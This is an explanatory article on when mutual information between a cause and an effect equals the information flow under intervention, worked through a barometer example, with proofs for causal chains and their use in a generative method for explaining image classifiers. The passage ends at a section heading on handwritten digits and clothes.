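# When mutual information between a cause and an effect equals the effect of an intervention

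## Causal graphs, interventions and mutual information

Mutual information measures the strength of the association between two quantities. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from observing the other, usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The effect of an intervention is what happens to one quantity when somebody changes another. Two quantities can have high mutual information even if neither affects the other, so mutual information does not in general give the effect of an intervention. However, if a cause acts on an effect along a chain of influences, and no other route connects the two, their mutual information equals an information-theoretic measure of the causal effect. A 2020 method for explaining image classifiers (programs that sort pictures into categories) relies on this equality.

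Stating the equality exactly requires causal graphs, which show what an intervention changes, and a few quantities from information theory. This section introduces both with a small example about the weather.

When air pressure drops, a barometer falls, and a storm often follows. A falling barometer therefore predicts storms but does not cause them. The example goes back to Richard Jeffrey in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997). Suppose that pressure is low on half of all days, and that the barometer falls on those days and no others. A storm follows low pressure with probability 0.9 and high pressure with probability 0.1. Only four combinations of pressure, barometer reading and weather are then possible.

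| Pressure | Needle | Storm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | falls | yes | 0.45 |
| low | falls | no | 0.05 |
| high | steady | yes | 0.05 |
| high | steady | no | 0.45 |

A table like this, which gives a probability for every combination of values, is a joint distribution. It contains everything we could learn from observations alone, however many we made.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. "Directly" is relative to the variables in the diagram: the influence does not pass through any of the others. The arrows never lead from a variable back to itself, which is why the technical name is directed acyclic graph. The variables with arrows into B are the parents of B. For the weather example the graph is

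barometer ← pressure → storm

The most informative feature of this graph is the missing arrow between barometer and storm. An arrow means only that there may be an influence, possibly a weak one or none at all, whereas a missing arrow means that there is none. Pearl (2009) notes in *Causal inference in statistics* that the causal assumptions are in the missing links. The missing arrow here represents a claim about the world that is not in the table of probabilities.

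The graph also fixes how the joint distribution breaks up into factors. Provided that the diagram leaves out no common cause of two of its variables, the joint probability is a product with one factor per variable, and each factor is the probability of that variable given its parents:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Write z for the state of the pressure, b for the barometer and s for the storm. Then

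p(z, b, s) = p(z) p(b | z) p(s | z)

and the first row of the table is 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.45. Probability theory on its own would allow a similar product for any three variables, but with p(s | z, b) as the last factor. The graph is what permits dropping b from it.

The causal reading of such a product further assumes that each factor represents a separate mechanism, and that someone can alter one mechanism without affecting the others. For example, pressure acts on a barometer's needle through the instrument and on the storm through the atmosphere, so breaking the barometer doesn't affect the atmosphere.

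### Setting a variable instead of observing it

An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable X to the value x from outside, regardless of its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the idea with a randomised drug trial. Education and health insurance normally influence who takes the drug, but in the trial a coin flip decides instead. On the graph, an intervention removes every arrow into X and leaves the arrows from X in place.

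In the formula, setting X to x removes the factor for X, because that factor described how X got its value before the intervention. All the other factors stay in the product, with X fixed at x wherever it appears as a parent. This rule is called truncated factorisation. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, obtains it by treating each factor as an equation and replacing the equation for X with X = x.

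Now suppose that someone opens the barometer and pushes the needle down. The factor p(b | z) disappears:

p(z, s | do(b)) = p(z) p(s | z)

Adding up over the two states of the pressure gives the probability of a storm:

p(storm | do(needle falls)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Holding the needle steady also gives a storm probability of 0.5. But there is a storm on 90% of the days when the needle falls by itself, so observation gives p(storm | needle falls) = 0.9. The interventional and observational calculations differ in a single term.

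p(s | b) = Σ p(z | b) p(s | z)

p(s | do(b)) = Σ p(z) p(s | z)

Both sums run over the states of the pressure. Seeing the needle fall raises the weight on low pressure from 0.5 to 1, because it shows that the pressure is low. The weight stays at 0.5 when someone pushes the needle, because the push gives no information about the pressure. The conditional probability p(y | x) describes the cases in which X happened to take the value x, while p(y | do(x)) describes all cases as they would be if X were set to x.

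Conditioning and intervening give the same result for some pairs of variables, such as pressure and storm. Pressure has no parents in this graph, so deleting its factor p(z) removes no arrow, and p(s | do(z)) equals p(s | z). If a device could force the air pressure low, a storm would be 90% likely, the same probability estimated from the log for low pressure.

### Confounders and back-door paths

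Pressure is a confounder of barometer and storm: a common cause of both, which makes them associated even though neither affects the other. A path in a causal graph is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point, and the path barometer ← pressure → storm shows how the confounding works. Its first arrow points into the barometer, the variable whose effect is in question. A path of this kind is a back-door path, because it enters the supposed cause, in Pearl's image, through the back door. It can carry association, but no intervention on the barometer travels along it, since the intervention cuts that first arrow. (Some back-door paths carry nothing. Where two arrows on a path meet head to head, the path is blocked unless the analyst conditions on the variable at which they meet, or on one of its effects.)

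If the confounder is on record, an analyst can often recover the effect of an intervention without performing one. Suppose that a set of variables Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y and contains no effect of X. Then

p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z)

The formula measures how Y depends on X among cases with the same value of Z, then averages over the values of Z as they normally occur. It can't be computed from a perfect barometer's records, because the barometer never falls on a high-pressure day and so no log contains data on how often a storm would follow if it did. A barometer that sometimes erred for reasons unrelated to the weather would provide that data. Storms would follow a tenth of its false alarms, and the formula would correctly give 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. With the perfect barometer, the only basis for the answer 0.5 is that the graph has no arrow from the barometer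 to the storm.

### Entropy and the information measures

How strong is the association between barometer and storm? Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, supplied the basic unit of account, the entropy of a variable:

H(X) = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy measures the uncertainty about X before anyone observes it. It is zero when one value is certain, and for a variable with n possible values it reaches its maximum, log₂ n bits, when all of them are equally likely. A yes-or-no variable that comes out "yes" with probability q has entropy

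h(q) = − q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

which rises from 0 at q = 0 to 1 bit at q = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at q = 1. At q = 0.1 and at q = 0.9 it is 0.469 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. It equals the entropy of Y for each value of X, averaged with each value weighted by its probability. Shannon showed that this average never exceeds H(Y), but a particular observation of X can leave an observer more uncertain about Y than before.

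Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

Mutual information measures how much, on average, observing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The second form shows that swapping X and Y doesn't change the value, so mutual information is symmetric. It is never negative and is zero only when X and Y are independent.

For the weather, storms occur on half of all days, so H(storm) = 1 bit. After a glance at the needle the probability of a storm is either 0.9 or 0.1, and either way 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain. Barometer and storm therefore share

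1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits

Relative entropy compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same values:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

The relative entropy D(P ‖ Q) measures how far P departs from Q, and it is zero only if they are the same. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. If P is a fair coin and Q a coin that always lands heads, D(Q ‖ P) is 1 bit but D(P ‖ Q) is infinite, because a single tail rules out Q. Mutual information is the relative entropy between the actual joint distribution p(x, y) and the distribution p(x) p(y) that would hold if the two variables had the same individual frequencies but were independent. The joint probabilities for barometer and storm are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. Each would be 0.25 if the two were independent, so the formula again gives 0.531 bits.

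Conditional mutual information is the same comparison within groups of cases that agree on a third variable:

I(X;Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [ p(x, y | z) / ( p(x | z) p(y | z) ) ]

Conditional mutual information measures how much information X and Y still give about each other, on average, once Z is known. For barometer and storm given pressure it is zero, because the needle adds no information about the storm once the pressure is known. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) points out that when one variable merely copies another, the conditional mutual information given the original must be zero, even if the copy has a strong influence of its own. A perfect barometer copies the pressure, so the zero does not prove that the needle has no effect on the storm.

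### The same 0.531 bits under two graphs

Imagine, then, a stranger world in which the needle really does drive the weather. Pressure moves the needle, the needle brings on storms, and pressure has no other way of affecting them:

pressure → barometer → storm

Suppose a storm follows a falling needle with probability 0.9 and a steady needle with probability 0.1. The joint distribution is now p(z) p(b | z) p(s | b), and every entry matches the table above. No amount of logged data could therefore distinguish the two worlds. Both have 0.531 bits of mutual information between barometer and storm, and a conditional mutual information of zero.

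The two worlds behave differently when somebody pushes the needle. In the second world, deleting the factor p(b | z) leaves p(z) p(s | b), and summing over the pressure gives p(s | do(b)) = p(s | b). A forced fall therefore makes a storm 90% likely, just as an ordinary fall does. Pearl derives the same equality for a graph of this shape without assuming anything about the form of the influences. No calculation on the joint distribution could therefore have told the two worlds apart, which illustrates Pearl's point that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption".

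In the logs, the needle and the storm share 0.531 bits of mutual information in both worlds. Suppose a coin flip now decides each day whether the needle falls, so that it falls as often as before but regardless of the weather conditions that day. The mutual information is then 0 bits in the ordinary world, where the needle has no effect on the storm, and still 0.531 bits in the stranger world, where the needle causes it. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) calls mutual information under this kind of intervention information flow. The observed mutual information equals the information flow only in the stranger world.

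## Information flow and the proof that it equals mutual information in a chain

Letting a coin decide each day whether the barometer's needle falls is a small randomised experiment. For any cause A and effect B, Ay and Polani define the information flow in such an experiment as

I(A→B) = Σ p(a) Σ p(b | do(a)) log₂ [ p(b | do(a)) / Σ p(a′) p(b | do(a′)) ]

The outer sum runs over the values a of A, and the inner sum over the values b of B. p(a) is how often A takes the value a when nobody intervenes, and p(b | do(a)) is the probability of b when somebody sets A to a. The denominator averages that probability over all settings a′, weighted by p(a′), which gives the frequency of b across the whole experiment. For each a, the inner sum is therefore a relative entropy that measures how far setting A to a moves the distribution of B from its average across the experiment.

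For the two weather worlds, the formula gives the same values as before, 0 and 0.531 bits. In the world where the needle has no effect, the numerator and denominator are both 0.5, so every logarithm is zero. In the world where the needle causes the storm, the inner sum when the needle is forced to fall is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.531. The sum is the same when the needle is held steady.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out that removing the intervention marks from the formula for information flow leaves ordinary mutual information. Comparing the two quantities therefore means asking when p(b | do(a)) equals p(b | a).

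Janzing and colleagues describe information flow in terms of a communication channel, which is a rule that assigns to each input a probability for every output. The interventional probabilities p(b | do(a)) form a channel from A to B, and information flow is the mutual information between the channel's input and output when the inputs occur with A's usual frequencies. An experimenter could measure it by setting A at random with those frequencies and computing the mutual information between A and B in the resulting data. Because the random setting does not depend on anything that normally determines A, any association between A and B in these data comes from the effect of A on B.

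Ay and Polani motivate the measure with an analogy to tracing water in a river. Hydrologists add a dye that the river doesn't normally contain and look for it downstream. The equivalent for information would be to inject noise into one part of a system and look for it elsewhere. A little dye shows where the undisturbed water goes because amounts of water add up. Ay and Polani acknowledge that amounts of information don't, so a small injection of noise need not reveal the flow in the undisturbed system. They compute the flow from interventional probabilities instead.

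### Imposing a third variable

Sometimes the question is how much A affects B while something else stays put. For this Ay and Polani define the information flow from A to B imposing S. To impose a variable, as *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) explains the word, is to intervene in the system and set its value. The formula is

I(A→B | do(S)) = Σ p(s) Σ p(a | do(s)) Σ p(b | do(a), do(s)) log₂ [ p(b | do(a), do(s)) / Σ p(a′ | do(s)) p(b | do(a′), do(s)) ]

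*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) interprets each term as the mutual information between A and B in an experiment where someone holds S at s and randomises A with the frequencies p(a | do(s)). The outermost sum averages these terms over the usual frequencies of S.

Imposing a variable can block part of a flow. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, a sender holds two symbols, and the receiver copies the first directly and gets the second through an intermediate variable. If the symbols are independent fair bits, the total flow from sender to receiver is 2 bits. Imposing the intermediate variable blocks the second symbol and leaves a flow of 1 bit.

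Imposing a variable can also increase a flow. Suppose W is a fair bit, X and Y both copy it, and Z is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they agree. The flow from W to Z is 0 bits, because X and Y always agree and Z stays 0 whatever value W is set to. But if an intervention holds Y fixed, Z changes whenever W does, and the flow is 1 bit. Conditioning on Y instead of imposing it gives a conditional mutual information I(W;Z | Y) of 0 bits, because W never varies among observed cases with the same Y.

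### Flow in one direction only

Mutual information has the same value in both directions. Information flow does not, and the chain behind the classifier method shows why. A latent variable α (one that the data don't contain directly) influences an input X, which influences an output Y:

α → X → Y

Setting Y from outside cuts the arrow from X to Y. This doesn't change how the latent variable α gets its value, so p(α | do(y)) = p(α) for every y. Each ratio in the formula is therefore 1, so I(Y→α) is zero. But I(Y;α) equals I(α;Y), which is positive whenever the chain transmits any information.

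Ay and Polani prove in general that the flow from A to B can be positive only if there is a path from A to B along which every arrow points forward. Since following the arrows in a causal graph never leads back to the starting point, at most one of I(A→B) and I(B→A) can be positive. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) shows the same for a related measure it introduces, causal information gain. Mutual information can therefore equal the flow in at most one direction, unless all three quantities are zero, and its value alone does not show which direction that is.

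### The premises and the proof

The argument that I(α→Y) = I(α;Y) has three premises.

1. The causal graph is right: α influences X, X influences Y, and the diagram leaves out no common cause.
2. No open back-door path connects α to Y.
3. The intervention draws α from its usual distribution.

In the chain no arrow points into α, so a correct graph already rules out back-door paths. The proof needs only the absence of back-door paths, not a fully correct graph. If the graph omitted a direct influence of α on Y, it would be wrong, but the equality would still hold.

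The main step is to show that p(y | do(α)) = p(y | α). The chain's joint distribution has one factor per variable:

p(α, x, y) = p(α) p(x | α) p(y | x)

To condition on α, divide by p(α) and add up over the values of X:

p(y | α) = Σ p(α) p(x | α) p(y | x) / p(α) = Σ p(x | α) p(y | x)

To intervene on α, delete its factor and add up in the same way:

p(y | do(α)) = Σ p(x | α) p(y | x)

The results agree because the factor for α in the product is p(α), so deleting it is the same as dividing by p(α). If α had a cause u that also influenced Y, the factor would be p(α | u), and deleting it would not be the same as dividing by p(α).

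Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions, gives the same result from the shape of the graph alone. The rule that matters here is called action/observation exchange. It permits replacing do(a) by a plain observation of a,

p(y | do(r), do(a), w) = p(y | do(r), a, w)

provided that Y and A are independent given R and W in an altered graph, from which one has removed all arrows into R and all arrows out of A. In the chain there is no R or W to deal with. Removing the arrow out of α leaves α on its own beside X → Y, so α and Y are independent in the altered graph and the exchange is allowed.

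The alteration removes every arrow out of α, and every route by which α could affect Y starts with one of those arrows. Any association that remained between α and Y would therefore have to come through a back-door path. Since no association remains, all the association in the original graph is the effect of α on Y.

What is left is substitution. Writing p(y | α) for p(y | do(α)) in the definition of information flow gives

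I(α→Y) = Σ p(α) Σ p(y | α) log₂ [ p(y | α) / Σ p(α′) p(y | α′) ]

The denominator is now the ordinary probability p(y), and p(α) p(y | α) is the joint probability p(α, y). Hence

I(α→Y) = Σ p(α, y) log₂ [ p(y | α) / p(y) ] = I(α;Y)

Only this last step needs the premise about the usual distribution. The weights p(α) appear both outside the logarithm and in the denominator, and they equal the observed frequencies only if the intervention uses those frequencies. With other weights, p(y | do(α)) would still equal p(y | α) for each α, but the averages would differ.

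### Markov chains and independent factors

Ay and Polani derived the equality for Markov chains before it was used on classifiers. A Markov chain is a sequence X₀ → X₁ → … → Xₙ in which each variable depends only on the one before. Using what they call "a small calculation", they showed that the information flow from any stretch of the chain to any later stretch equals the mutual information between the two. They wanted to check that their measure agreed with existing practice, since physicists were already using mutual information between past and future to describe how a system carries information through time.

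Their result also covers variables that have causes of their own, such as X₃, whose parent is X₂. The path that leads backwards from X₃ runs through X₂ and X₁ and ends at X₀ without reaching X₄, so it adds no non-causal dependence between X₃ and X₄. The stranger weather world is a sequence of this kind. Ay and Polani add that mutual information and information flow no longer agree between the parts of a composite system, such as two processes that influence each other.

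O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, prove the equality for the graph on which their explanation method relies. It is the chain with one addition, a second group of latent factors β that also feeds into the input X. They require α and β to be independent. The calculation then runs as before, except that the sum also covers β:

p(y | α) = p(y | do(α)) = Σ p(β) p(x | α, β) p(y | x)

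The weight in the observational version is p(β) because α and β are independent. If they had a common cause, observing α would give information about β, and the weight would be p(β | α), whereas intervening on α would leave it at p(β). The latent factors in the paper are continuous, so integrals replace the sums, but the argument is the same.

Their Proposition 2 is the equality I(α→Y) = I(α;Y). They obtain it from a more general statement, Proposition 6, about the flow that imposes β:

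I(α→Y | do(β)) = I(α;Y | β)

The proof applies the exchange rule separately to p(y | do(α)), p(α | do(β)) and p(y | do(α), do(β)), and substitutes the results into Ay and Polani's definition. Proposition 2 is the case where no variable is imposed. In the example where Z compares two copies of W, the corresponding equality failed, with a flow of 1 bit and a conditional mutual information of 0. It failed because the imposed variable Y was a copy of W, so observing Y revealed W but setting Y did not. In this proof, neither observing nor setting β changes the distribution of α.

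In this graph imposing β can never reduce the flow from α. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues show that

I(α;Y | β) = I(α;Y) + I(α;β | Y)

and the last term cannot be negative. It may be positive even though α and β are independent, because knowing a common effect can make independent causes informative about each other. Their illustration is an auction at which paintings sell for their beauty or their historical value. On hearing that a painting without historical value has sold, one can infer that it is probably beautiful.

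### A noisy copy of a noisy copy

Let α be 0 or 1 with equal probability. X is a copy of α, flipped with probability 0.1, and Y is a copy of X, flipped with probability 0.2. The flips are independent of each other and of α.

Y differs from α when exactly one of the two copying steps fails, because two failures cancel out. The probability of that is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

In observations, p(Y = 1 | α = 1) is the share of cases with α = 1 in which Y is also 1. Half of all cases have α = 1. Cases with α = 1, X = 1 and Y = 1 have probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36, and cases with α = 1, X = 0 and Y = 1 have probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. Dividing their sum, 0.37, by 0.5 gives 0.74. If someone sets α to 1 instead, X is 1 with probability 0.9, so Y is 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

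All three variables are fair bits, so each mutual information is 1 bit minus the entropy of the relevant error.

| Pair | Error | Mutual information | Flow forwards | Flow backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α and X | 0.10 | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0 |
| X and Y | 0.20 | 0.278 bits | 0.278 bits | 0 |
| α and Y | 0.26 | 0.173 bits | 0.173 bits | 0 |

As a check, we can compute the flow from α to Y from its definition. Setting α to 1 gives the two values of Y probabilities of 0.74 and 0.26, while each averages 0.5 over the experiment. The relative entropy is 0.74 log₂ 1.48 + 0.26 log₂ 0.52 = 0.173 bits. Setting α to 0 gives the same relative entropy, so the flow is 0.173 bits.

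If the experimenter sets α to 1 in 90% of trials instead of half, Y still agrees with α 74% of the time. But Y is now 1 in 69% of trials, so it is less uncertain before α is known, and the mutual information in the experiment falls to 0.064 bits. The mechanism and the effect of each individual setting are unchanged. The observed 0.173 bits equals the result of an experiment that sets α to 0 and 1 equally often, as happens without interference, but it need not equal the result of an experiment that uses other frequencies.

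### Why the flow shrinks along the chain

The value for α and Y, 0.173 bits, is smaller than both of the others. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality. In a chain α → X → Y,

I(α;Y) ≤ I(α;X) and I(α;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

No treatment of X, however clever, can give Y more information about α than X had.

The reason is that Y learns about α only through X. One can split the information that X and Y jointly give about α in two ways, depending on which of them one looks at first:

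I(α;X) + I(α;Y | X) = I(α;Y) + I(α;X | Y)

In the chain, I(α;Y | X) is zero because Y adds no information about α once X is known. I(α;Y) is therefore smaller than I(α;X) by I(α;X | Y), the information that X adds about α once Y is known. Here that is 0.531 − 0.173 = 0.358 bits. Similarly, I(X;Y) exceeds I(α;Y) by I(X;Y | α), which is 0.105 bits. This part of the association between X and Y comes from copying errors in X that are unrelated to α but are reproduced in Y.

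The values in bits do not multiply along the chain (0.531 × 0.278 would be 0.148). What combines simply is the errors.

Because flow and mutual information are equal here, the inequality also holds for flows, so the flow from α to a distant effect can't exceed the flow to a nearer one on the same chain. This result depends on the choice of measure and on the distribution from which the intervention draws. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, found a counterexample for causal information gain. This measure is the uncertainty about the effect before anyone intervenes minus the uncertainty afterwards, averaged over whatever mix of interventions the user chooses.

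In their example, the first variable takes one of two values with equal probability. If it takes the first value, the middle variable takes one of two states at random. If it takes the second, the middle variable always takes a third state. The last variable merges the two random states into one. If an experimenter always sets the first variable to its first value, uncertainty about the middle variable falls by half a bit, from 1.5 bits to 1, while uncertainty about the last variable falls by a whole bit, from 1 to 0. By this measure, the intervention gives more control over the last variable than over the middle one.

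The anomaly comes from subtracting an uncertainty under one distribution of the cause from an uncertainty under another. If the experimenter had used both values equally often, as they occur without intervention, both gains would have been 1 bit, equal to the mutual information and the information flow. In a chain, causal information gain equals mutual information if the interventions follow the distribution the cause has without intervention, and the data-processing inequality then applies to it too.

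### Trivial, mistaken or neither

The proof takes a few lines, and some readers have questioned whether the result is worth having. In the public reviews of *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy et al., NeurIPS 2020), the third reviewer wrote that in such a simple chain causal arguments "immediately collapse into information arguments", and called Proposition 2 more of an observation than a result. The first reviewer thought the causal framing was unnecessary. Because α and β are at the root of the graph, most of the tools of causal inference aren't needed.

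The second reviewer instead objected that mutual information is a measure of association, and "you can never measure causality with a statistical association metric". The reply did not change this reviewer's mind.

These objections are hard to reconcile. If the causal quantity reduces to mutual information in this graph, then an association metric does measure a causal effect there. The second reviewer is right about mutual information without a graph, as the two barometer worlds show. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also warn that the causal reading is "predicated on our modeling decisions" and that mutual information is in general correlational. But the remark fails as an objection to the proposition, because the proposition assumes the graph.

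The proof is trivial, but its premises may be easy or very hard to justify, depending on where α comes from. In the classifier method, researchers draw the numbers in α at random and feed them to an image generator. Nothing upstream influences the draw, so a log of such draws is already the log of a randomised experiment, and no separate intervention is needed. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* treats the independent noise terms in a causal model the same way, because their association with the observed variables is always causal and unconfounded. Observing them is therefore equivalent to intervening on them. If α were instead a latent variable inferred from hospital records, nobody would have drawn it at random, and the absence of common causes would need a separate argument.

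In other systems, the difference between observing and intervening is nonzero and measurable. *Directed Information* (2026) considers an input sequence and an output sequence in which past outputs can influence later inputs. The mutual information between the sequences splits into a part that runs from input to output and a part that runs back. The backward part equals the average gap between conditioning on the inputs and intervening on them. *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) describes the opposite extreme from the chain, in which the variables in question have no effect on the rest and all of the mutual information comes along paths with arrows pointing towards them. Confounding is also why *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) replaces mutual information with an interventional counterpart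 in a method for compressing data.

The fourth reviewer seems closest to the truth. Earlier methods had already used mutual information to select informative features, and this reviewer considered that a respectable justification in itself, to which the paper added a new interpretation. The NeurIPS area chair, summarising the discussion, leaned towards acceptance but reported that "the feeling that causality is not really needed here still remains".

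Computing the mutual information does not require any causal assumptions. In the noisy-copy example, training the same system on the same objective gives 0.173 bits whether or not one knows about information flow. The equality shows when those bits can also be read as the result of an experiment on α. That causal reading depends entirely on the graph, so anyone who doubts it should check how α gets its values and whether anything else connects α to Y. A more accurate estimate of the mutual information would not settle the matter.

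## How the equality was used to explain image classifiers

The causal reading of the mutual information depends on how α gets its values, and in the classifier method a random number generator supplies them. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues designed the method to explain a trained classifier without looking inside it. The classifier takes a picture X and returns a probability for each class. The method needs these probabilities and their gradient, which describes how they change when each pixel changes slightly. It doesn't need labels for features such as colour or thickness.

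The explanation consists of a few adjustable factors and a generator g, a neural network that turns the values of the factors into a picture. One group, α, should affect the classifier's output, and the other, β, should supply the rest of the variation in real pictures. For example, if a classifier sorts coloured shapes by colour, a successful explanation has colour in α and shape in β. A user changes one factor at a time and watches the picture and the classifier's output. To explain the classification of a particular picture, the user starts from the factor values that reproduce it.

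A generator that has learned the data well keeps changes to an image realistic. Altering pixels directly would be simpler, but most such changes produce pictures unlike anything in the data, and a classifier's response to those is of little interest. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues liken explanations based on such pictures to telling a loan applicant that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan.

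The causal graph is (α, β) → X → Y. Y is the class that the classifier assigns, which may differ from the true class, because the explanation has to cover the classifier's mistakes too. More precisely, Y is drawn at random according to the probabilities that the classifier returns. α and β have the same role in the graph, so any difference between them has to come from training.

### The objective

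Training leaves the classifier fixed and looks for the generator that maximises

I(α;Y) + λ · D

The first term is the effect of α on the classifier's output, which equals the mutual information in this graph. The second term, D, increases as the generated pictures more closely resemble the real ones, and λ sets the weight of D.

Both terms are necessary. With only the first, the generator could produce just two meaningless images, one that the classifier confidently puts in each class. If the sign of α decided which image appeared, the mutual information would be 1 bit, the maximum for two classes, but the user would learn nothing about real pictures. With only D, the features that matter to the classifier could end up in any of the factors.

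For pictures, the generator is one half of a variational autoencoder. The other half, the encoder, estimates which factor values would produce a given picture, and the generator turns those values back into a picture. D rises as the reconstructions get closer to the originals. It falls as the encoder's estimates differ more from the prior, the distribution the factors are supposed to have. In the prior, the factors are independent, and each is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

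### The estimate is a simulated experiment

I(α;Y) has no formula when the generator and the classifier are neural networks, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues estimate it by sampling. In their experiment with handwritten digits, every training step includes the following procedure.

1. Draw a value of α from the prior.
2. Draw 25 values of β from the prior, generate a picture from each together with α, and run the classifier on all 25 pictures.
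3. Average the 25 sets of class probabilities. The result estimates p(y | α).
4. Repeat for 100 values of α, and average the results to estimate p(y).
5. Take the entropy of p(y) and subtract the average entropy of the 100 estimates of p(y | α).

If α had only two values, and the pictures for those values had average probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of being an 8, the estimate would be 0.531 bits. The arithmetic is the same as for the barometer and the storm.

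This procedure simulates the randomised experiment in Ay and Polani's definition. The computer sets α, runs the generator and then the classifier, and records the output. All three premises of the proof hold by construction because α and β are drawn separately from the prior.

Mutual information computed from passive data can differ from the effect of an intervention. Suppose someone runs the encoder on a collection of real pictures, half showing red circles and half showing blue squares, and computes the mutual information between the estimated factors and the classifier's outputs. If the classifier responds only to colour, shape still shares 1 bit with the output, although it has no effect. In the simulation, the computer samples colour and shape independently, so the mutual information between shape and output is 0, provided the generator can produce a red square.

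The simulation measures how α affects the classifier's response to generated pictures. Real pictures influence the result only through D, so with a poor generator the simulation can correctly measure an effect that is of no interest.

The estimate is also biased slightly upward. It is an average of relative entropies and can't be negative, so a factor with no effect will usually score slightly above zero if other factors do affect the output. A small positive value for one of the β factors is therefore weak evidence that the factor has any effect.

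The sampling takes a lot of computation. Each training step requires 2,500 generated pictures (100 × 25), so the full 8,000 steps required 20 million. The training set for the same experiment contained 9,943 real pictures.

### A linear case with an exact solution

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also study a case simple enough to solve on paper. The data are points from a normal distribution that has the same spread in every direction. The classifier divides the space with a flat boundary. Its probability for class 1 is

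p(Y = 1 | x) = σ(a · x)

where a is a vector at right angles to the boundary, called its normal, and σ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The generator is linear. In two dimensions, with one factor of each kind, it produces

x = α w + β v + noise

so α moves the generated point along the direction w, and β moves it along v. Training only has to find the two directions.

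Their Proposition 3 shows that, for any positive λ, the solution has w parallel to the normal a and v perpendicular to it. Changing α therefore moves the point straight across the boundary, while changing β moves it parallel to the boundary without changing the classifier's output.

The proof begins with H(Y), which is 1 bit whatever the directions, because the generated points lie symmetrically around the boundary. The mutual information therefore depends only on how uncertain Y remains once α is known. Averaging over β and the noise gives

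p(Y = 1 | α) = σ( α (a · w) / √(1 + (a · v)² + γ |a|²) )

where γ is the variance of the noise. The further this probability is from one half, the less uncertainty remains. The numerator is largest when w lies along a, and the denominator is smallest when v is at right angles to a. D, meanwhile, reaches its maximum for any two directions at right angles to each other, provided that w and v have the correct length. The best solution for the first term is also one of the best for D, so the value of λ makes no difference.

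A numerical example shows how the first term selects the direction. In this example, a has length 2, there is no noise, and w and v are perpendicular unit vectors, so the generator reproduces the data exactly in every row of the table.

| Angle between w and a | Probability of class 1 at α = 1 | I(α;Y) | I(β;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.977 | 0.539 bits | 0 |
| 45° | 0.793 | 0.213 bits | 0.213 bits |
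| 90° | 0.500 | 0 | 0.539 bits |

Judged by D alone, the three generators are equally good. Only the first separates what matters to the classifier from what doesn't.

The two terms can also conflict. The second example in the paper is an "and" classifier, whose probability for class 1 is the product of two such curves:

p(Y = 1 | x) = σ(a₁ · x) σ(a₂ · x)

The normals a₁ and a₂ are at right angles, so this probability is high only in one quarter of the plane. This time there are two α factors and no β. The output varies most along the diagonal that leads into that quarter, and the mutual information is highest when both factors point along it. But then every generated point lies close to a single line. The real data spread out in all directions, so D is highest when the factors are at right angles. With a small λ both factors end up near the diagonal, and a larger λ moves them apart.

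So for this classifier, the explanation depends on λ, which the user chooses. If λ is small, the user sees two nearly identical factors and could conclude that the classifier responds to one property, although it tests two.

### Choosing the number of factors

Before training, the user has to choose the number of α factors, the number of β factors and λ. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues propose a procedure, Algorithm 1, for choosing them. The user first trains the generator on D alone, with only β factors, and adds factors until D stops improving, which fixes the total number. The user then converts β factors into α factors one at a time, and after each conversion raises λ until D is back near its earlier level. When a further conversion no longer increases I(α;Y) noticeably, the user returns to the settings from before that conversion.

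The procedure does not specify when a curve has levelled off or how close D must come to its earlier value to count as restored. Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, called the description vague and had to supply their own definitions. For example, they treated D as restored when it came within 5% of its earlier value, and they started λ at 0.001. For the classifier that separates 3s from 8s, they arrived at one α factor, nine β factors and λ = 0.001, compared with one, seven and 0.05 in the original. They found no significant difference in the results, so in this case the explanation does not seem to depend much on the settings.

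### Handwritten digits and clothes

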